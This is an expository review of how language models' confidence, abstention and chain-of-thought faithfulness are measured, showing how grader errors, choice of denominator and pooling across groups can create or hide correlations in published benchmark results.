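| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information score before | Information score after |
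|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral moved from the highest information score to the third highest, and the correlation weakened to −0.80. On Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.00. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with only four models, because a third of the possible orderings give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and informative confidence are inversely related.

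The models still differ in how informative their confidence is, but accuracy does not predict which model's confidence will be more informative. Llama 3 Base has about twice Gemma's information score on TriviaQA, and the intervals around the two scores are far apart.

In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) still cite results from before the correction. They also report that larger models generally seem better at monitoring their own answers, but warn that this finding is based on few data points, from either small models or commercial ones of undisclosed size.

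### How a grader can create a correlation

The original grader accepted an answer only if it matched a listed correct answer exactly or was spelled almost the same, so it tended to reject a correct name inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human judgements, it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. At those rates, two models that were both right 60% of the time would score 28% and 44%.

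This explains the errors in accuracy, but a correlation also requires the discrimination scores to move. Suppose three models are identical except in how they phrase their answers. Each is right on 60 of 100 questions, with high confidence in 40 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, and low confidence in the rest. Their true AUROC is 0.71. The terse model always gives just a name. The mixed model writes a full sentence for half of its low-confidence right answers, and the wordy model does so for all of them. If the grader rejects every full sentence, it produces these scores:

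| Model | Right answers missed | Measured accuracy | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0 | 60% | 0.71 |
| Mixed | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Wordy | 20 | 40% | 0.92 |

The grader has marked the wordy model's hesitant right answers as wrong, so low confidence now seems to predict mistakes very well. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is −1.00 across the three models, even though they do not actually differ in either.

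The sign of the false correlation depends on which right answers the grader marks wrong. If it rejected a third of the wordy model's right answers at each confidence level, measured accuracy would again be 40%, but AUROC would fall to 0.64. The wordy model would then appear both less accurate and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the false correlation would be positive.

Correcting the grades lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. The original grader probably tended to reject right answers in which Mistral had less confidence, since rejecting right answers regardless of confidence would have made the original AUROC lower than the corrected one.

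Santilli and colleagues proved that grading errors independent of confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favour one way of measuring confidence over another, whereas errors linked to confidence distort the comparison. The result for independent errors applies when all methods use the same graded answers. It does not extend to comparisons between models if the grader makes more errors on some models' answers than on others'.

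The distortion was strong in their experiments, which included answer length as a mock measure of confidence. Length did about as well as serious methods when the grader counted overlapping words, but it came last when another language model did the grading. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers.

Cacioli made a simpler repair, a grader that also accepts any answer containing a listed correct answer word for word. This raised agreement with human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that this method gives credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Hopper, a particular concern for Mistral's long answers. That study also tried a language-model judge, but the judge did not reach the minimum accuracy the researchers had set in advance.

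The corrected scores still contain grading errors. Cacioli had people check another 630 answers from seven models and found that 18.4% of those the new grader marked wrong were right. This error rate still differs between models by a factor of 2.4, so the correlations of −0.80 and 0.00 could change again.

### Findings inside each model

Comparisons within a model are less exposed to this problem. If a model is equally wordy about history and sport, a grader that dislikes long answers will lower its scores in both. Three of Cacioli's within-model findings survived the correction:

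- Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models. Gemma's information score was 0.079 there, against 0.275 in pop culture and entertainment.
- Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but hardly changed the information score in three of the four models. In Llama 3 Base, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.
- Keeping only the more confident half of a model's answers raised accuracy in every model, and by more in models with higher information scores.

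The best choice of model can depend on whether it has to answer every question. Gemma is the most accurate when the models answer everything, at 62.7% against 58.4% for Llama 3 Instruct. If each model answers only the half of the questions where its confidence is highest, Llama 3 Instruct gets 82.8% right and Gemma 80.1%. A hospital that can send the other half to a person would therefore do better with Llama 3 Instruct, even though it is less accurate overall.

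Regrading changed some details. Under the old grades, Gemma's weakest domain was geography, which is now slightly ahead of science. A grader can also mark correct answers wrong more often in one domain than another, for instance where answers have many accepted spellings, so grading errors can still bias within-model comparisons, though these are safer than between-model ones.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the grading problem because the answer is a single letter. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions in six subject groups and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which was also the least accurate model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash matched Opus 4.6's accuracy (95.1%) but had an AUROC of 0.731.

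The atlas also reports a within-model correlation of 0.01 between accuracy and AUROC across the six subject groups, after subtracting each model's averages. A model's confidence was therefore no better at separating right answers from wrong ones in the subjects where the model was more accurate. On average, confidence discriminated worst in formal reasoning and natural science, and best in applied and professional subjects, where accuracy was lowest.

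The near-zero correlation does not rule out a moderate relation, because the AUROC estimates are noisy enough to hide one. AUROC is hard to measure when a model makes few mistakes, and the median number of wrong answers per model and subject group was only 20. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern of AUROC across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (the median correlation was 0.16).

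Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC without any improvement in how a model judges its answers. The rise from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B came mainly from removing errors. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently answered wrong, but was only 2.7 points less confident on the rest. The rise from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 reflects better judgement of the errors that remained. Opus 4.5 fixed only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but was 7.9 points less confident on the rest.

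Errors can occur in collecting the confidence as well as in grading the answers. In the atlas's first version, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530, but the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it could not find a stated one. Without these values the AUROC is 0.800, although the remaining questions are not a random sample.

### Guessing who wrote an exam answer

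Models can differ greatly in how confident they sound even when their confidence is almost no guide to whether an individual answer is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, written by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The boy's answer was the most formal, and most of the models often attributed it to an adult.

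The table combines four versions of the task, which differed in what the models were told about the texts. The last column is the models' average confidence when they were right minus their average confidence when they were wrong, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Correlation with correctness | Extra confidence when right (points) |
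|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 34% | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 22% | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 | +0.2 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was detectably more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, by 2.5 points. Average confidence varied much more between models, with 26 points between the lowest and highest. About 60% of the variance in stated confidence lies between models, so stated confidence is a better guide to which model gave an answer than to whether the answer is right.

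More confident models do not deserve more trust here. Mean confidence and accuracy correlate at about −0.5 across the six models, though six models are too few to establish a trend. DeepSeek V4 was 20 points more confident than Claude Fable 5 but answered correctly only about a quarter as often.

All of these correlations are based on three texts. If a model always misjudges one text and sounds sure about it, that alone can make the correlation negative. Each model also matched all three texts at once, so one mistake forces another and the answers are not independent. Lee presents the work as a case study, and the correlations would probably differ with other texts.

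### When confidence hardly varies

DeepSeek V4's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 points. When a model's confidence is almost constant, it usually does not correlate strongly with correctness. Lee argues that it cannot, but a model that gives 100% confidence when right and 99% when wrong has a correlation of +1.

A narrow range of stated confidence can weaken the correlation between confidence and correctness, because confidence also varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose a model is right half the time and this unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the model's confidence averages 20 points higher when it is right than when it is wrong, the correlation is 0.89. If the gap is only 2 points and the unrelated variation is unchanged, the correlation is 0.20.

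A narrow range of confidence can't explain every weak correlation in Lee's study. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest spread of confidence but a correlation close to zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the narrowest spreads and a detectable negative correlation.

Rounding adds to the problem, because confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both get the same number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each of six models gave 78% to 92% of its answers one of three confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and got 79% of those right, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 78%. About two-thirds of its mistakes therefore came with a stated confidence of 100. On a single set of questions, those figures would limit AUROC to about 0.57, however well the model ranked its other answers. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79, averaged over three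 datasets, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

A model that reports only a few different confidence values can still separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models marked pupils' work. Gemini Lite reported only three confidence values, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and had an AUROC of 0.678. Claude Haiku was only slightly more accurate (91.7% against 89.5%), but its AUROC was 0.857.

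A tester with access to a model's output probabilities can use them instead of stated confidence, since they vary continuously. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across four models, while confidence based on output probabilities reached 0.63 to 0.75. A weak within-model correlation may therefore be due to how the tester measured confidence, and the model's probabilities may contain more information about which answers are right.

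Stated confidence sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model on 99 TriviaQA questions with carefully checked grades. The DeepSeek model got only nine of those questions wrong, so its AUROC depends on the confidence it stated for those nine answers.

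## Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance

A model can also show that it is unsure by saying "I don't know", which a user can act on without interpreting a confidence figure. Testers can count these abstentions alongside right and wrong answers to test whether models that know more are also better at admitting what they don't know. The correlation can be positive or negative, depending on which questions the testers count in the denominator.

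### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tested 36 models on 6,000 short factual questions. The questions cover six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. For one question, models had to give the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The models had no search tools. They were told to give only the answer and to admit when they did not know it, because that was better than getting it wrong.

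Another model graded each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from these counts:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination here, whether or not the model believes it, so the hallucination rate does not measure lying.

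The table combines published scores with others that follow from them through the formulas:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

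Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 was more likely to give a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. Haiku 4.5 was far less accurate than either but hallucinated much less often. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on the index to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

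Newer models score much higher. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, and renamed the index the net score. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

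The most accurate model had a hallucination rate far above the lowest. Fable 5.1's scores imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's scores imply an accuracy of about 59%. Argon was outside the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. These leading models are too few and too extreme to estimate a correlation across all current models from, but they show that high accuracy does not guarantee a low hallucination rate.

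### The questions a model failed

One advantage of leaving correct answers out of the hallucination rate is that easy questions hardly affect it. Suppose a model gets 4,200 of 6,000 questions right, gets 900 wrong and abstains on 900. Its accuracy is 70%, its net score is 55 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the tester drops 1,000 questions that the model got right, accuracy falls to 64% and the net score to 46, but the hallucination rate stays at 50%. So the change of question set probably explains little of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%.

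However, each model's rate has a different denominator. Haiku 4.5's rate covers 84% of the original questions, while Gemini 3 Pro's covers only 46%, and those questions are probably harder on average. This difference can create or hide a correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate.

Consider an invented test with 60 obscure questions and 40 very obscure ones. No model gets a very obscure question right. Model J gets 10 of the obscure ones right, while K and L get 50:

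| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers on failed obscure questions | Wrong answers on very obscure questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| K | 50% | 2 of 10 (20%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| L | 50% | 1 of 10 (10%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

J and K admit ignorance equally readily on each kind of question, but K's hallucination rate is 21 points higher because very obscure questions make up more of its failures. A tester who compared only J and K would conclude that more accurate models hallucinate more. L admits ignorance more readily than J on both kinds of question, but their hallucination rates are almost the same.

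The bias can also favour the stronger model. If J and K gave wrong answers to 80% of the obscure questions they failed and 20% of the very obscure ones, their overall rates would be 53% and 32%. Comparing two models only on questions that both failed would remove this problem, but the set of shared questions shrinks as the tester adds models.

Abstention causes a further problem, because a model may decline questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose two models would each get 50 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The first answers every question, so its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is 100%. The second declines 20 questions, 10 of which it would have got right. Its accuracy is 40%, and its hallucination rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The two models have equal knowledge, but the more cautious one has both a lower accuracy and a lower hallucination rate. A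 group of models that differed only in caution would therefore show a positive correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate.

### Three denominators for the same answers

Data from Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, show how much the denominator matters. They asked 25 models for short overviews of people, businesses, paintings and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database. Software classed each response as an abstention, as aligned with a description of the subject, or as a hallucination. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had the same share of aligned responses, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean equal breadth of knowledge:

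| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Hallucinations as a share of attempts | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Hallucinations as a share of all responses that were not aligned | 49% | 96% |

Gemma hallucinated more than Llama on all three measures. The gap is 17 percentage points when hallucinations are counted as a share of attempts, 29 as a share of all responses and 47 as a share of failures. The two models may not know exactly the same amount, since Llama may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

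Across all 25 models, the choice of denominator changes the sign of the correlation between the share of aligned responses and the hallucination rate. Calculated from the published rates, the correlations are:

| Hallucinations divided by | Correlation with the share of aligned responses |
|---|---|
| Attempts | −0.69 |
| All responses | −0.49 |
| Responses that were not aligned | +0.35 |

The first correlation is negative partly because attempts are defined to include aligned responses. A model that knows more therefore has a lower rate even if it never admits ignorance.

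The positive correlation comes mostly from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, that abstained on more than a third of the questions. These six had few hallucinations, and abstaining also limited how many aligned responses they could give. Without them, the correlation is −0.03. Even when they are included, its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.65, so these data do not establish that more knowledgeable models are worse at admitting ignorance.

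Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, use another denominator. They asked models for long answers with citations in law, research, medicine and coding, and measured the share of claims that were unsupported. For coding, they counted whole responses instead. The more capable models in a family hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku was cautious on short questions, where it could abstain, but still made many unsupported claims in long answers.

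### Scores that combine knowledge and restraint

The Omniscience Index includes accuracy by design. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then:

index / 100 = A − H × (1 − A)

Two models that both have a hallucination rate of 50% but have accuracies of 30% and 60% score −5 and 40 on the index. The index therefore correlates with accuracy even when models don't differ in how often they admit ignorance on questions they can't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025 despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its score mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's.

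The news report *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes this 88% as a share of all answers, which is impossible for a model that got 54% right. Wrong answers were about 40% of the total.

A combined score can still be useful to someone choosing a model. Because a wrong answer lowers the index by as much as a right one raises it, a model raises its expected index by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower that threshold to one in three. They also acknowledge the odd result that, under the current rule, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models.

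Comparing the net score with general capability, as measured by Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, now adds another built-in correlation. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is one of the index's nine tests. If nine tests were uncorrelated and had equal weights and equal spread, each would still correlate at +0.33 with their average, because the average includes it. The 2025 version of the index did not include AA-Omniscience.

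Robertson and colleagues' accuracy score has the reverse problem, because it also rewards models for abstaining. Each question is worth up to three points, one for each correct fact, and an abstention earns one point. After a small adjustment for difficulty, Llama 3.1 8B scores 28.9% and Gemma 2 9B scores 19.5%. Abstentions account for about 10 percentage points of Llama's score and 1 of Gemma's, which is enough to explain the whole gap.

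### Questions that models should not be able to answer

To measure restraint on the same questions for every model, a tester can choose questions that none of them should be able to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 of these, with 750 of each kind:

- questions about invented people, places, works and scientific concepts
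- questions about events after the models' training data ended
- questions about real but very obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer

They tested 14 models without letting them reason before answering. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines three scores. Restraint is the share of questions on which a model abstained or hedged. Avoidance of false claims is 1 minus the share of all questions to which it gave an unqualified wrong answer. Calibration is 1 minus the ECE of its unqualified answers. The weights are:

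quotient = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

The quotient ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 5. Models with similar restraint could differ greatly in calibration:

| Model | Restraint | Calibration | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
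| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Across the 14 models, restraint and calibration correlated at +0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to +0.67. Restraint therefore did not reliably predict calibration, but a moderate positive relation is still possible.

The +0.99 correlation between restraint and avoidance provides little information about the models, because the two scores differ only by the share of questions that a model answered correctly without hedging, and correct answers were rare by design. Şenol and colleagues point out that the quotient therefore equals 0.75 × restraint + 0.45 × the share of questions answered correctly without hedging + 0.25 × calibration.

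The calibration score also has the problem of different denominators. It covers 72% of the questions for GPT-5.4 mini, which seldom declined to answer, but only 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Half the questions ask about an invented person or a missing value, so no answer to them can be right, and good calibration on them just means low confidence. When the researchers weighted the four kinds of question equally in the calibration score, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from first to fourth on the quotient.

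Grading errors also exaggerated the differences between models. A rule-based program classified the responses. Compared with human labels on a sample of 560 responses, it underestimated restraint by 14 percentage points on average, and the error was about 12 points smaller for Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still ranked in the top four on the human labels.

### A check that every model passes

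Şenol and colleagues also tested whether low scores came from a lack of basic ability. They put the missing values back into 259 of the documents and asked the same questions. The models got 99.2% of these right, with between zero and five errors each. GPT-5.4 mini made no errors, so its low rank on the quotient, twelfth of 14, can't be explained by an inability to find an answer in a short document.

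The check cannot show whether general capability matters, because the models' scores on it hardly differ. If every model had a true success rate of 99.2%, each would make about two errors on average, and chance alone would produce a range of scores close to the one observed. A correlation between these scores and the quotient would mostly reflect chance, so Şenol and colleagues drew no conclusions from one.

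Small real differences between models would not make a correlation much easier to detect either. Chance gives each model's score on 259 questions a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points. If the models' true success rates had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, real differences would make up only 12% of the variance in the scores. A true correlation of 0.80 between capability and the quotient would then appear as 0.80 × √0.12, or about 0.27, which a study of 14 models could not distinguish from zero. Testing whether capability matters requires questions hard enough to produce larger differences between models. Şenol and colleagues accept that scores on a harder test might correlate with the quotient.

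### Whether one model abstains where it knows less

The 259 restored documents are more informative about behaviour within a model. The models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing, but almost always answered correctly once the researchers restored it, so they were not simply refusing to answer questions about documents.

Noticing a gap in a document may be a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of 14 models on documents with missing values but tenth on questions about invented subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented subjects. Across models, scores on these two kinds of question correlated at −0.14, with a wide interval, while scores on invented subjects and obscure facts correlated at +0.91.

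Fan and colleagues tested gaps in knowledge with 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for invented items and for real but little-known ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items than on the real ones, where they guessed more. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of a real painting or paper, which gives the model some chance of guessing right. If so, models are most likely to hallucinate when they have a little relevant information, which fits the finding that their confidence falls too slowly as questions get harder.

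GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned before answering, especially on little-known items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

Hallucination did not clearly depend on the domain in this experiment, but 50 questions per group may have been too few to detect moderate differences. AA-Omniscience has many more questions per domain, and its top-ranked model varies by domain. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, Grok 4 in health and in science, and GPT-5.1 in business. These rankings do not show in which domains a model abstains, because an index of 0 on 100 questions could come from 50 right and 50 wrong answers or from 10 right, 10 wrong and 80 abstentions.

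Reporting accuracy and abstention separately for each domain would help, but the two would still be negatively correlated by construction, since an abstention cannot count as a right answer. Suppose a model can answer half the questions correctly in both law and history, but withholds 10% of its answers in law and 40% in history, regardless of whether they are right. Its accuracy would be 45% in law and 30% in history. It would therefore appear to abstain more in the domain where it can answer fewer questions, although it can answer half of them in both.

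A tester can avoid this by asking every question twice, once allowing the model to abstain and once requiring an answer. The accuracy of the required answers measures what the model knows in each domain, and the tester can compare that accuracy with how often the model abstains there when allowed.

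## Languages within one model: a link between groups that vanishes inside them

Comparing a model's knowledge and abstention across domains keeps the model fixed, but each data point is still an average over many questions, and the relation between averages can differ from the relation between single questions. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models depend more on their written reasoning in languages with less training text. The models did depend on it more in languages where they were less confident. Within each language, however, they did not depend on it more for answers they were less confident in.

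### Altering the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reaches the answer. Resck and colleagues measured one part of this, which is how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They had a model reason and answer, altered the reasoning, and checked how probable the original answer still was. They altered it in four ways:

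- They cut everything after the first third.
- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They replaced one word with its opposite.
- They paraphrased the first three-quarters and let the model write the rest again.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 98% after the original reasoning and 60% after the altered version. The main faithfulness score is the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability, ln(0.98 / 0.60) = 0.49. The other two scores are the fall in the probability itself, 38 percentage points, and whether a different answer becomes more probable than this one, which does not happen here. The 98% is the simplest of nine measures of confidence, five of which describe the answer and four the whole chain of reasoning.

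In the study, four small open models (Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Aya) answered the same 1,347 MMLU questions in eight languages. Half of the subjects, such as world religions, mainly test knowledge, and the other half, such as algebra, mainly test reasoning. As a rough guide to how much training text the models had in each language, the researchers used the amount of text in that language in a large web collection. The collection has about 2.8 trillion words and word fragments in English and about 43,000 in Yoruba.

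Faithfulness in this sense is only one aspect of honesty. A model that learned the capital of Australia in training may ignore an error in its written reasoning and still answer "Canberra", which is honest but gets a low faithfulness score. A model can also depend on its written reasoning but leave out something that influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a test for such omissions. The tester adds a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The results depend on how the tester checks. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three classifiers on the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. The overall faithfulness rates from the classifiers differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and some models changed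 places in the ranking.

### From −0.97 to −0.01

On knowledge questions, changing one word lowered the answer's probability by more than about 1% for 4% of English answers and 35% of Yoruba answers. When the probability fell, the size of the drop did not vary reliably with the amount of text in the language. On reasoning questions, the average score stayed about the same across languages. Resck and colleagues propose that a model relies on its written reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. It can recall fewer facts in a language with little text, but it has to work out algebra in every language.

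For knowledge questions and one-word changes, confidence and faithfulness correlated at −0.97 across the eight language averages, but at −0.01 across the answers within each language. A relation that disappears within groups is a special case of Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls Yule's association paradox.

A correlation pooled over all answers could easily hide the between-language correlation of −0.97. If only 5% of the variance in each score lay between languages, the pooled correlation would be 0.05 × (−0.97) + 0.95 × (−0.01), or about −0.06.

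Resck and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 216 combinations of three faithfulness scores, four alterations, nine confidence measures and two types of question. The mean absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. Averaging the published results over the three faithfulness scores shows where the difference is largest:

| Confidence in | Type of question | Between languages | Within languages |
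|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Knowledge | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| The answer | Reasoning | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| The chain of reasoning | Knowledge | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| The chain of reasoning | Reasoning | 0.41 | 0.07 |

Eight unrelated points would give a mean absolute correlation of about 0.31 by chance, so the 0.26 in the third row is no evidence of a link between languages. The evidence of a link is much stronger for confidence in the answer. Absolute values also omit the sign, so the 0.47 does not mean that less confident languages showed more dependence in every combination.

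### Two meanings of "within one model"

Correlations within one model can differ depending on whether they are computed across languages, domains or single questions. For example, a model can be more honest in the domains where it is more accurate without being more honest on the questions it is more likely to get right.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a strong relation across 29 subjects between Gemma 2 9B's accuracy and how often corrupted reasoning led it to a wrong answer, which happened more often in subjects where it was less accurate. They took reasoning that had led the model to a correct answer, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 7.5% of trials in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Because they measured difficulty by accuracy over a whole subject, the result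 does not show whether the model follows corrupted reasoning more often on a hard psychology question than on an easy one.

The figures of −0.97 and −0.01 also combine answers from all four models, so differences between the models could hide a link that exists within each one. In a related experiment, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models were more likely to follow misleading text when they were less confident. For Claude, however, the link had opposite signs under two wordings of the task, and the two cancelled out in the pooled data.

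### A cause that acts on a whole language

Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on a whole language should produce this pattern. Having little text in a language would lower average confidence and raise average dependence on reasoning, without linking the two from question to question. Suppose a tester sorts 100 answers in each of two languages by confidence and counts how many move after a one-word change:

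| Language | More confident half | Less confident half |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Yoruba | 18 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

If average confidence is lower in Yoruba, the averages for the two languages show a clear link between low confidence and dependence. Within each language, however, confidence does not predict which answers will change.

This explanation seems incomplete to me. Even in Yoruba, a model can recall some facts and not others. If it relies on its reasoning for the facts it cannot recall, and is less confident about them, the link should also appear between questions in the same language. The link may be missing because the researchers measured confidence in the answer after the model had written its reasoning. A model that cannot recall a fact may reason its way to an answer and then give it a probability of 99%. A better test would measure the model's confidence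 in an answer it gives before any reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked DeepSeek-R1's confidence from the start of its reasoning, using a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In responses to MMLU questions where confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. This is a link between individual responses, although part of it may come from differences between MMLU's 57 subjects. How often the model changes course also doesn't directly measure how much its answer depends on the reasoning.

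### Noise in single-question measures

Measurement noise can also hide a real link between questions. The effect of changing one word depends partly on chance, since the word may be crucial to the argument or make no difference. Suppose a language has equal numbers of confident and unsure answers, and that each confident answer would be overturned by 20% of the possible one-word changes to it, and each unsure answer by 40%. If the tester makes one change per answer, confidence correlates with being overturned at only −0.22. With 20 separate changes per answer, the correlation between confidence and the share of changes that overturn the answer is −0.71, and with unlimited changes it is −1. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of this noise, so language averages can correlate strongly even when single answers barely do.

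But noise of that size would not explain a correlation of −0.01. The study had roughly 20,000 usable answers to knowledge questions, enough to easily detect a correlation of −0.22. The noise would have to be much larger, or the real link much weaker.

The measures make a link harder to detect. Confidence hardly varied, since 93% of English answers and 63% of Yoruba answers had a probability above 99%. The main score also starts from the same probability used to measure confidence. An answer that drops from 99% to 50% scores 0.68, while one that drops from 70% to 50% scores 0.34. Confident answers therefore look more dependent on reasoning, which could offset a real link in the other direction.

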